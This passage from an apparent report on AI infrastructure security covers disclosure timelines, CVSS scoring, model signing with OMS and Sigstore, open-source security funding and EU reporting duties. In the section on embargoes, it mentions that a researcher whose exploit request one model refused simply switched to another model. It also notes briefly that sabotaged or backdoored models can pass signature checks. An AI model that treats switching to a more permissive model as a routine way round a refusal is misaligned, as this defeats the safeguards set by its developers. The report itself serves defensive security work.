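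This is consistent with PyTorch's policy, and the developers couldn't have removed the risk with a small patch. But scanners usually ignore withdrawn advisories, so an operator who has never read the policy loses a warning about a real danger.

vLLM's developers take a middle position. They tell operators to isolate the network between machines, yet they still accept reports of code execution over that network, and their policy gives it as an example of a high-severity flaw, one level below critical. This seems the better approach. Operators get an advisory and a patch, and the rating takes into account that an attacker first needs access to a network that should be private.

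### Reports that nobody answers

In late January 2026, the security company Striga reported two flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows. The updater did not check that a downloaded update came from Ollama's developers, although the macOS version did. According to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*, Striga got no reply from the address in Ollama's security policy. It then wrote to a maintainer's personal address and got one acknowledgement.

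After five weeks, the Polish government's computer emergency team, CERT Polska (2026), took over. It assigned the CVE numbers and published the flaws on April 29. Because the maintainers had not supplied the range of affected versions, it could list only those tested, 0.12.10 to 0.17.5. Striga examined later releases and found the same code up to 0.22.0. Version 0.23.0 also lacked a fix, so Striga advised users to turn off automatic updates.

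During the same months, Ollama's maintainers did answer Cyera about the memory leak, but only after 23 days. They were evidently willing to fix serious flaws, so reports may have been getting lost in a general mailbox. A dedicated address with two people responsible for reading it would be an easy improvement.

In a similar case, CERT/CC published six SGLang flaws on July 30, 2026, with no patches available, after trying and failing to coordinate with the maintainers. Some of the flaws let outsiders run code, and another could reveal the server's keys. CERT/CC could only advise operators to restrict network access, turn off unused features and disable pickle in messages between processes. In October, vuln.today listed another SGLang flaw with a proposed fix that was still waiting to be reviewed and accepted.

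A coordinator who publishes a vulnerability shows attackers where to look, but one who stays silent leaves operators unaware of a flaw that others may find independently. CERT/CC's notice listed steps operators could take immediately, which makes publication easier to defend.

Abandoned software is worse, because there may be nobody to receive a report. TorchServe's developers have at least announced that they won't release more patches. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, an industry group that plans to coordinate fixes for important open-source packages and act as "maintainer of last resort" for those with no active maintainer. It will fix only the latest version of these unmaintained packages, so users of older versions will still have to upgrade or find a replacement.

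### One flaw, several severity scores

NVIDIA warns that its scores reflect an average across many kinds of installation and may not match the risk at a particular site. The Ollama memory leak shows how much the assumptions matter. For this flaw, the CVSS 3.1 score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)), where C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. High harm counts as 0.56, low as 0.22 and none as 0.
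- Exploitability is 3.89 if an attacker can reach the server over a network and needs no login, or 2.52 if the attacker must already be on the same machine.

The published score is based on high harm to confidentiality, none to integrity and high harm to availability. These ratings give an impact of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44), or 5.18, and a total of 9.07, which rounds up to 9.1. Red Hat judged the harm to availability to be low, which reduces the impact to 4.22 if nothing else changes.

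| Assumption about the deployment | CVSS 3.1 score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable over a network, high harm to availability | 9.1 | Critical |
| Reachable over a network, low harm to availability | 8.2 | High |
| Reachable only from the same machine, high harm to availability | 7.7 | High |

The last row matches Ollama's default when a user installs it directly on a computer. Each of the three scores is reasonable for some users, but a company that treats only critical flaws as urgent would respond to them differently. The severity rating also depends on the CVSS version. OpenCVE's *Ollama heap out-of-bounds read in GGUF tensor parsing leaks server process memory* (2026) lists 9.1 under version 3.1 and 8.8 under version 4.0, which moves the same flaw from critical to high.

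CVSS has an "environmental" score that lets operators replace the vendor's assumptions with their own. NVIDIA recommends that customers calculate it. A small team probably won't do so for every advisory, but it can at least check whether strangers can reach the vulnerable program.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays researchers for valid reports. PyTorch's policy refers to reward guidelines, while NVIDIA offers only public acknowledgement. Companies with AI products sometimes pay directly. Willison describes OpenAI paying $5,000 for a ChatGPT flaw, an amount he thought was low for something so serious.

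huntr is a bounty platform for open-source AI software, including projects too small to run their own programme. OffSeq reproduces an account by a researcher who reported five Ollama flaws and several in LiteLLM, with links to the published huntr disclosures. The researcher's repositories include causes, working demonstrations and suggested fixes, which is about as much help as a maintainer can expect from a stranger.

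Payment can also encourage people to send many weak reports, especially now that AI can write a convincing one in seconds. Risky Bulletin contrasted the bounty market with the organisations that had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model and could check their findings before submitting them. Requiring a working demonstration, as NVIDIA does, moves some of this checking to the reporter. It is hard to say whether huntr has improved reports overall, because no public figures seem to compare paid and unpaid reports on the same projects.

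### What AI-assisted discovery changed in 2026

In 2026, AI models became good enough at finding flaws to overwhelm some maintainers with valid reports. For example, Willison (2026) reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the cloud storage copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026. That is about 240 times the earlier monthly rate.

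About three quarters of the new reports Craig-Wood received contained something that needed attention, so better filtering could have spared him only about a quarter of them. He used AI tools to sort the reports and draft fixes, but still had to review the results. GitHub's CVE assignments also slowed from two or three days to three or four weeks, so he had to release fixes while the CVE numbers were still pending.

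rclone is one project, and it isn't AI software, but others have described similar pressure. In May, Daniel Stenberg wrote about the unprecedented load on the team behind curl, a program for transferring data, according to Willison. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Varun Badhwar, head of the security company Endor Labs, put the share of recently found and validated open-source flaws with a patch at under 5%. His company sells products for this problem, and some of those flaws may have been reported only days earlier, so the figure probably exaggerates how many will stay unpatched.

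Maintainers disagree about who is responsible for the risk to users. In *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, Perez (2026) quotes an exchange from a security mailing list in which one participant argued that projects put their users at risk if they reject truthful reports. Eli Schwartz replied that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other Linux Foundation backers were putting users at risk. Both have a point, since a true report is useful whoever sends it, but a company that can generate hundreds of them also has the resources to send patches.

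### Why embargoes protect less

An embargo works only if outsiders can't discover the flaw before the fix is ready. PentesterLab (2026) explains that defenders used to have some time after a patch was published, because an attacker had to find the relevant change, understand it and build an exploit. An AI model can now explain a change in seconds, and retrying costs almost nothing.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, saw signs of this in August. About ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion, his website began to receive requests that tested for the same kind of flaw. Automated scanners send such requests all the time, so the timing might have been a coincidence. His own experiment is more persuasive. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his report that his agents found the exploit before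 the public patch existed, starting from only a rough idea of the flaw. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This weakens the case for vLLM's practice of fixing moderate flaws in public. An attacker who watches the repository could learn how to crash servers before a release is available, and might notice a more serious flaw in the same code. But preparing every fix privately would slow review and give vLLM's small team more to coordinate. Publishing a release within hours of the public change might be a better compromise.

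Longer embargoes also increase the risk that details leak before a patch is released. According to Willison, the security company Wiz used AI models on August 19 to find a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. Wiz reported it on August 24. PHP's developers acknowledged the report on September 21 and released patches on October 21. Exploits were already circulating the night before because someone had leaked details from the coordinated disclosure. Each additional organisation that gets early notice makes such a leak more likely.

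Saini, in *Thought Leadership*, raises a different objection to private clearing houses that give fixes to paying or approved members first. He thinks they make open-source security depend on subscriptions and memberships. Members may well need early access, especially if they run hospitals or banks, but everyone else runs the vulnerable code for longer while more people know about the flaw.

### How long fixes take

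Published timelines allow a rough comparison:

| Case | First reply | Fix | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp file-parser flaws, 2024 | Not published | 6 days | Not compared here |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, 2024 | Not published | 26 days, but incomplete | With the fix |
| Ollama memory leak, 2026 | 23 days | 22 days | 88 days |
| Ollama Windows updater, 2026 | None from the official address | None by version 0.23.0 | About three months |
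| PHP, 2026 | 28 days | 58 days | 58 days |

Ollama's maintainers wrote the fix for the leak a day before they told Cyera about the change. Hugging Face also acted fairly quickly after the safetensors audit, but it had helped arrange the audit and knew when the findings would arrive.

These cases are too few and too unusual to establish a typical timeline for AI software. Researchers are more likely to publish a timeline when a flaw is serious or a vendor behaves badly. The projects' advisories usually give their publication date but not the date of the report, and the reservation date in a CVE record can be earlier or later than either. A project could supply most of the missing information by adding the date it received the report to each advisory.

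### Installing fixes automatically

If attackers need only minutes to understand a patch, operators who install updates once a month are exposed for most of that month. Scans by Xu and colleagues suggest that few Ollama operators update even that often. Automatic updates would protect people who never read advisories.

An updater can also run new code on every machine where it is installed. Ollama's Windows client installed updates silently without checking who had made them, so anyone who could interfere with the download could have supplied their own program. Automatic updates therefore need digital signatures, and the client must reject any file whose signature is missing or invalid.

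Even a genuine update can stop a server from working. LMCache's patched workers and servers reject the old message format, so an automatic update that reached only some machines would break the connections between patched and unpatched ones. A new version of vLLM may contain hundreds of unrelated changes, any of which could slow a model down or alter its answers.

A company with 50 inference servers could reduce this risk by updating one first and sending it a saved set of prompts. If speed and answers look normal after 15 minutes, its deployment system updates the other 49 and keeps the old version ready in case of trouble. Servers that depend on each other have to be updated together. The rollout might take an hour or two, much longer than an attacker needs in the worst case, so the operator should also restrict access to the vulnerable feature while the test runs.

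Developers can make quick updates safer by releasing security fixes separately from new features. They should also label the fixes clearly, as Cyera advised Ollama's maintainers to do with the memory leak. Leaving a fix unlabelled used to hide the flaw from attackers as well as users. An AI model can now recognise a security fix from the code alone, so omitting the label mostly keeps the information from users.

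## Model signing and the work of open-source security foundations

A digital signature lets a software updater reject a program that didn't come from its developers. Models need the same protection because someone who downloads one from a public hub usually can't tell whether the files are the ones its publisher released. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has developed a tool and a file format for signing models. Foundations like OpenSSF also pass money from AI companies to open-source projects, though little of it has visibly reached AI software.

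### The organisations and what they have delivered

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts PyTorch, Kubernetes and many other open-source projects. It also houses OpenSSF, where companies and developers write shared security tools and standards, and Alpha-Omega, which pays for audits and security staff. By March 2026, Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants totaling more than $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

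The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) mainly writes guidance and is separate from the Linux Foundation. *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), published by the international standards consortium OASIS Open, describes CoSAI as an OASIS Open project with more than 40 industry partners. Its sponsors include Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

OpenSSF's AI/ML Security Working Group develops model signing. Mihai Maruseac, who worked on it at Google before moving to OpenAI, leads the group. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists software releases next to a course, new subgroups and presentations. An operator can't use all of these in the same way:

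| Output | Producer | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model-signing` 1.1.1 | OpenSSF and Sigstore | Software that signs and verifies models | Released October 2025, labelled alpha |
| OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) | OpenSSF | Specification for the signature file | Published June 2025 |
| *Signing ML Artifacts* | CoSAI | Guidance | Published November 2025 |
| *AI Incident Response Framework* | CoSAI | Guidance | Published November 2025 |
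| *Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development* | OpenSSF | Free course | Launched October 2025 |
| Guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI | OpenSSF | Guidance | Announced November 2026 |
| OMS version 2 | OpenSSF | Plan | Still under discussion in July 2026 |

The signing software can detect a tampered model, whereas guides and courses help only if people apply them. OpenSSF (2026) counted nearly 20,000 enrolments across all its free courses in 2025, but that doesn't show what anyone did differently afterwards. A lot of the guidance also overlaps. The working group holds regular meetings specifically to coordinate with similar groups, and in November OpenSSF (2026) announced that it had joined another, MOSAIC, which aims to map and align AI security standards.

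### How OMS signs a model

Signing relies on hashes, the same kind of file fingerprints that remote attestation uses to identify a program. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature that covers a whole folder of files. The process works as follows:

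1. The publisher's tool hashes each file in the model's folder.
2. It lists every file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
5. If the publisher uses the Sigstore service, the tool also records the signature in a public log.
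6. Before loading the model, the user's tool checks who signed the manifest and whether the signature is valid.
7. It hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

The manifest normally includes the configuration, the tokenizer and any Python code stored next to the weights, so changing that code would also make the check fail, unless the publisher had told the tool to ignore the file.

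Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why OMS doesn't sign each file separately. If it did, an attacker or a careless user could combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. One signature over a single archive would prevent this, but people who needed only part of the model would have to download and check all of it.

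Hashing takes much longer than signing because the tool must read every byte of the model. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 GB, so a machine that hashes 1 GB per second needs 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The tool can split large files into pieces and hash each one separately. Intel and Purdue University are working with OpenSSF on checking models' integrity on GPUs.

### Three files, one of them altered

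Suppose a publisher signs a model with three files, and an attacker who has broken into the hub changes the configuration. The hashes here are invented and shortened to six characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | `4f1c9a` | `4f1c9a` | Match |
| `config.json` | `b82e07` | `19d5c3` | No match |
| `tokenizer.json` | `c603fd` | `c603fd` | Match |

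A single mismatch makes the tool reject the whole model. The attacker could try to hide the change by putting `19d5c3` in the manifest. All three hashes would then match, but the signature check would fail because the publisher signed the original manifest.

The attacker could instead sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be mathematically valid, so the user's tool also needs the identity of the expected signer. For this reason, the software has default settings for signing but none for verification, according to Sigstore's *model_signing*.

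Deleting the signature is the attacker's easiest option. It works against anyone whose software accepts unsigned models, which includes nearly everyone today.

Red Hat ran a similar test on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2. The tester signed the model and then deleted its configuration file, and the tool reported "Signature mismatch".

### Signing with a key or a verified identity

With ordinary key signing, the publisher creates a private key to sign models and a public key that users need to check the signatures. This requires no outside service, but the publisher must keep the private key secret for as long as anyone relies on it. Anyone who stole the private key could sign malicious models until users learned to stop trusting the key.

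Users also need the right public key. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* have them download NVIDIA's certificate, which contains the key, from the same NVIDIA service that supplies the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both the model and the certificate, so a careful operator would keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier download.

Sigstore, an open-source project that is also part of OpenSSF, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method for all models. A researcher who signs a model with it goes through these steps:

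1. The researcher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which confirms their identity to Sigstore.
2. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the researcher's identity and expires after about 10 minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore adds an entry to its public log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change old ones.

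A company's automated training system can sign in much the same way, using an identity of its own.

Someone who verifies the model a year later will find an expired certificate, but the log entry shows that the researcher signed while the certificate was still valid. The verifier must also specify the expected identity and login provider. For Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* gives these as `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and IBM's login service.

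The log also helps publishers notice signatures they didn't make, but only if somebody monitors it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) instructs publishers to monitor the log for their identity. A rogue insider can still sign and release a model in the company's name, so Sigstore's developers overstate what the log can do when they argue that it prevents this.

Identity-based signing also depends on Sigstore's own code. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on December 3, 2026, describes a flaw that could have let someone who stole a single login token produce valid signatures indefinitely. The flaw arose from how Sigstore checked public keys combined with how it handled timestamps. Chainguard reported it on November 22, and Sigstore's developers released fixes the same day. The model-signing tool uses Sigstore's Python library, so people who verify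 models should update that library as well.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular signer approved a model's files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the signer is honest or the model is safe. Someone could sign a malicious pickle file with their real email address, and it would pass every signature check.

Signatures can expose impostors, but only to users who know which identity to expect. A user who accepts any valid signature could still load an impostor's model. Maruseac said on OpenSSF's podcast in July 2026 that several accounts on Hugging Face publish Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name isn't enough.

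Signing also protects a model only from the moment the publisher signs it. Google (2025) notes that the guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an insider sabotaged a checkpoint, as the ByteDance intern did, and the company later signed the finished model, the signature would be valid even though the model was damaged. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature at every later use, including when another model is built from the signed one. That could detect a stored checkpoint altered by an outsider, but not one altered by an insider with permission to sign.

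Maruseac also points out that people can't tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious. File scanners look for hidden code, so they would miss harmful behaviour that a model learned in training. An operator running a signed model from an unfamiliar publisher therefore still needs a safe file format and a sandbox. If the publisher is well known, the signature removes the risk that someone replaced the files in transit.

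### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest in adopting model signing. It says that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. A separate NVIDIA document described complete coverage as an "eventual goal", so some older models may be unsigned.

Other publishers are more tentative. IBM calls its Granite signatures experimental and warns that the feature may change. OpenSSF says that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has also adopted signing. Red Hat uses its ordinary product key to sign a Granite model that it distributes as a container image. Its own version of the model-signing tool was still a "Tech Preview" in April 2026, according to PyPI (2026).

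Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, tried a design that requires less work from users. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account identity, then checks the signature and displays the result. Most users would never need to run a command, but they would have to trust Kaggle's check or repeat it themselves.

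In July 2026, Maruseac named NVIDIA and Kaggle, but not Hugging Face, as the hubs that had adopted model signing or were adding it.

Model loaders don't generally verify signatures by default. Maruseac said the frameworks PyTorch and JAX might in future check signatures before loading models. He also suggested adding the check to programs like Ollama, which download models for the user.

Even NVIDIA's own inference servers, sold as NIM, don't check the signatures. They automatically compare each downloaded file with a checksum, which catches damaged downloads. To verify the signature, a user has to find the exact model version inside the container, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the verification tool. Few people will do this for a check that almost always passes. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an optional add-on that validates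 models on a cluster, which should suit companies with many servers better.

There seems to be no public count of signed models. DepScope's *model-signing*, a page on a site that tracks software packages, lists about 1,584 weekly downloads of the signing tool, many of them probably by automated systems. The figure leaves out people who rely on a hub's check, but it suggests that very few users verify models themselves.

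### Signing more than the finished model

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* describes three stages of adopting model signing. A company first signs its models, then links signatures to show which model came from which, and finally adds signed statements that software can check against the company's rules. The paper recommends OMS as a practical way to produce the signatures. Most publishers that sign today seem to be at the first stage.

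OMS version 2 is meant to support the later stages. Suppose a company trains model A, quantizes it to make model B and then tests B. It might want signed statements that B came from A and that B got a certain score. OMS currently needs a separate file for each statement, so a model with a few files of weights could end up with tens of signature files.

The working group has proposed putting all the statements in one file, one per line. But someone could then delete a line, such as one recording a poor test result, without invalidating the remaining signatures. As of July, the group had not settled on a format.

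It also plans to sign datasets and the instruction files that AI agents read. This should be easy because the software treats a model as an ordinary folder of files. With enough signed records, a company that found a problem in a dataset could look up every model trained on it.

### Where the money has gone

On March 17, 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage. The seven donors were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* in effect counts five companies, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. AWS said it contributed $2.5 million, a fifth of the total, so the five companies may have given equal amounts. The total is more than twice the $5.8 million that Alpha-Omega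 gave to 14 projects in 2025.

Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, lists up to $100 million in usage credits, $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. The credits pay for running Anthropic's models, not for maintainers' salaries, so the cash part was $4 million. It is unclear whether the $2.5 million was new money or Anthropic's share of the March grants.

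The clearest benefit to AI infrastructure is an audit of vLLM, which Alpha-Omega paid for and announced as complete on October 13, 2026. The security company X41 D-Sec did the audit with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges such audits. vLLM was a sensible choice because it is widely used and handles a lot of untrusted input.

Since May 2026, Alpha-Omega has also paid for security engineers inside open-source communities. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* explains that these "security engineers in residence" confirm that a reported flaw is real, help write the fix and coordinate its release. They work with communities such as Rust, PHP, Node.js and the Linux kernel, but the list of communities includes no AI framework or inference server.

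AI operators still benefit indirectly, because their servers rely on the Linux kernel and increasingly on Rust. Alpha-Omega's earlier grants also supported PyPI. But SGLang would be an obvious place for a paid engineer, because CERT/CC could not reach its maintainers regarding six flaws.

Other efforts are larger but harder to assess. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) covers Athena, a group of about two dozen companies led by Chainguard. By late June, Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, but those figures don't show how many patches the maintainers accepted or how many were for AI software.

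### Funders that also produce the reports

Several of these donors make the AI models that are flooding maintainers with security reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in the grant announcement that money alone would not solve "the problem that AI tools are causing today". On this view, AI companies are paying for a small part of the extra work they helped create.

The donors reply that the same models can do much of the repair work, as Stormy Peters, head of open-source strategy at AWS, argued when the grants were announced. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, reports that Kroah-Hartman was sceptical at first but later called some AI-written patches "pretty good". Zemlin has an interest in the argument because his organisation receives the grants, but Kroah-Hartman's change of mind is some evidence for it.

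How a company handles its findings may matter more than how much it donates. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The companies did the sorting and sent the reports privately. Even so, each project received an average of 16 or 17 reports, not far below the roughly 20 that rclone received in its first ten years.

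Anthropic has taken a different approach with OSS Scanner, which it launched in October 2026. According to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026), it sends AI-written reports that no person has reviewed, but only to projects that ask for them. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) presents the scans as a way to find flaws and decide which to fix first. Projects with several security engineers may prefer to get every finding quickly. A volunteer working alone would probably be better off with one of Alpha-Omega's engineers, who check each finding before passing it on.

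## Government guidance and legal duties

Model signing is voluntary, as are most of the security measures governments recommend for AI software. Compulsory rules cover fewer organisations. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds companies that sell software or devices in the EU. CISA sets deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers are already using.

### What the guidance asks for

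The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA led the first major set of government guidance, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, in November 2023. It is mainly for people who build AI systems. Under the guidelines, they should, for example, treat outside models as untrusted code, and scan and isolate them during import.

The US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies in several countries followed with *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024. It is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else built, so much of its advice concerns the machines and networks around the model.

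In January 2025, the British government published a *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* with 13 principles. The code separates what developers and operators "shall" do from what they "should" do, but even the "shall" provisions are voluntary. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard isn't law either, but customers can require it in a contract.

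The US standards agency NIST has also worked on a Cyber AI Profile, first released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In August 2025, NIST proposed control overlays that adapt SP 800-53, a long catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI. Federal agencies already have to use that catalogue, so the overlays may influence them more than the profile does.

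| Measure | What governments advise | Can someone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Require authentication and authorisation on exposed interfaces (2024 guidance) | Yes, by sending requests without a key |
| Sandboxed loading | Run models in hardened containers or virtual machines (2024 guidance) | Partly; these two options give very different protection |
| Network limits | Use firewalls with allowlists (2024 guidance) | Partly; the guidance doesn't specify what to allow |
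| Signatures | Check the origin and integrity of files with signatures and checksums (2024 guidance) | Yes, by altering a file and trying to load it |
| Patching | Provide security updates where possible (UK code) | Hardly; there is no deadline |
| Memory-safe languages | Publish a plan for memory safety by January 1, 2026 (*Product Security Bad Practices*, from CISA and the FBI) | Yes for the plan's existence, but not for its quality |

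Even the testable advice can leave gaps. An operator who sets vLLM's API key could pass the authentication test even though some routes still accept requests without it. A stricter rule would require every route to reject requests without a key unless the operator has listed that route as public.

Defenders of general wording usually argue that the same text has to suit both a hospital with one server and a cloud provider with thousands. The British government also published a separate implementation guide with examples. Keeping the examples separate is sensible because they are easier to update than principles, but an auditor still has to judge whether a particular container is "hardened".

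### The EU's reporting duty

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which include devices and software. Its first major duty for manufacturers took effect on September 11, 2026. They must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of their products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

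"Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. A researcher's private report of a new flaw therefore doesn't trigger the reporting duty. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains that the reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. Manufacturers don't have to report attacks they knew about before September 11, but they must report a newly discovered attack even if the flaw is old.

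Manufacturers file each report once, on a website that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to the national response team of the EU country where the manufacturer makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. That team passes it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available.

This is risky because a report may describe an unpatched flaw, and the PHP case showed that details can leak from a confidential process. The Act allows the first national team to delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances. If the manufacturer invokes this exception, ENISA also receives only part of the information at first. How well these measures limit the risk will depend on how willing national teams are to hold reports back.

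The maximum fine for breaking the reporting or product rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Springlex's *Article 64 Penalties*, a copy of the Act's text, lists two exemptions. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first warning, and open-source stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects, can't be fined at all. The original text accidentally left the largest fines outside these exemptions, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) fixed the mistake.

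The EU Cyber Resilience Act's main product requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Products must have a secure default configuration, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Manufacturers must also list each product's software components and, where technically feasible, release security fixes separately from new features. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, says that manufacturers generally have to support a product for at least five years. The guidance, which the Commission adopted on July 27, 2026, isn't legally binding.

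These requirements would make several of the defaults described earlier, such as a published example key in a gateway, hard to justify in a commercial product. But manufacturers can choose which engineering measures to use, and the Act doesn't require Rust, safetensors or a virtual machine.

### A company that sells an inference appliance

Suppose a German company sells a box containing GPUs, Linux and vLLM, and customers plug the box into their own networks. At 10:00 on Monday, December 7, 2026, the company's engineers confirm that an intruder has broken into a customer's box through an unknown flaw. The company releases a patch on December 16.

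| Report | Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Tuesday, December 8, 10:00 |
| Full notification with a first assessment | 72 hours after becoming aware | Thursday, December 10, 10:00 |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Wednesday, December 30 |

The company must also inform affected customers. For a severe incident, such as an attacker tampering with its update server, the final report would be due a month after the full notification.

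The first deadline leaves little time for paperwork. ENISA advises companies to register on its platform only when they have something to report, and says registration takes a few minutes for someone who already has an EU Login account with multi-factor authentication. The company should therefore set up these accounts for at least two employees in advance. National teams can verify the company's details later, because a representative can file up to 20 reports before verification becomes mandatory.

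The duty also covers boxes the company sold years ago. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, another law firm's guide, explains that reporting continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. So the company might have to report attacks on an old model that the Act doesn't require it to patch.

It is harder to tell whether a company must report a vLLM flaw that attackers have exploited on someone else's server when its own product contains the same version. ENISA refers manufacturers to the Commission's guidance on whether everyone who ships a component has to report an exploited flaw in it. A company that ships vLLM, PyTorch and an NVIDIA driver should settle this with its lawyers before the first such case.

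For boxes it sells from December 11, 2027, the company will be responsible for the whole product, including the open-source parts. It could give each box its own random key, close the ports that users don't need and check whether any of vLLM's routes work without a key. If the company finds a flaw in vLLM, it must report the flaw to vLLM's developers and share any fix it has written. Shared fixes could help maintainers who now receive many reports without patches.

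Boxes sold before that date generally escape the product requirements unless the company substantially modifies them later.

### A volunteer project

Suppose a student publishes a free GGUF loader on GitHub in her spare time. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, the Commission's guidance generally excludes freely available open-source software from the Act, as long as nobody markets it as part of a commercial activity. The student has no reporting duty, even if attackers exploit her loader. If the appliance company includes her loader in its box, it takes on the legal duties for that product.

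The student's position could change if she started selling a paid version, because she might then be its manufacturer. It wouldn't change just because companies used the free version.

A foundation that later adopts the project may become an "open-source software steward". Under the legal definition in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, a steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular open-source products intended for commercial use. The Linux Foundation could presumably be a steward for projects such as PyTorch.

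| | Appliance company | Steward | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting exploited flaws | Since September 11, 2026 | From December 11, 2027, for products it helps develop | No duty |
| Security of the product | Full requirements from December 11, 2027 | A documented security policy from December 11, 2027 | No duty |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | None | None |

According to Prighter's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, a steward's policy must encourage secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting of flaws by developers. Stewards will also have to report severe incidents affecting the systems they provide for development. In *Step 3*, the Linux Foundation advises projects to notify affected users as well as the authorities.

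These duties are modest, but they might have helped with SGLang, whose maintainers CERT/CC could not reach. A steward would need a process for handling reports. However, SGLang would first need a supporting organisation that meets the definition of a steward, and the Act doesn't require anyone to set one up.

### Complaints about the Act

Industry groups object to the number of overlapping EU laws. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry lobby group DIGITALEUROPE asked for one place to report incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and four other sets of rules. The Commission had proposed a single entry point for such reports. But comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) cite a paper, supported by six countries including Germany and France, that calls this inadequate. The six countries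 would rather make the reporting rules more alike. This seems the better aim, since a single entry point doesn't help much if each law still has its own deadlines and definitions.

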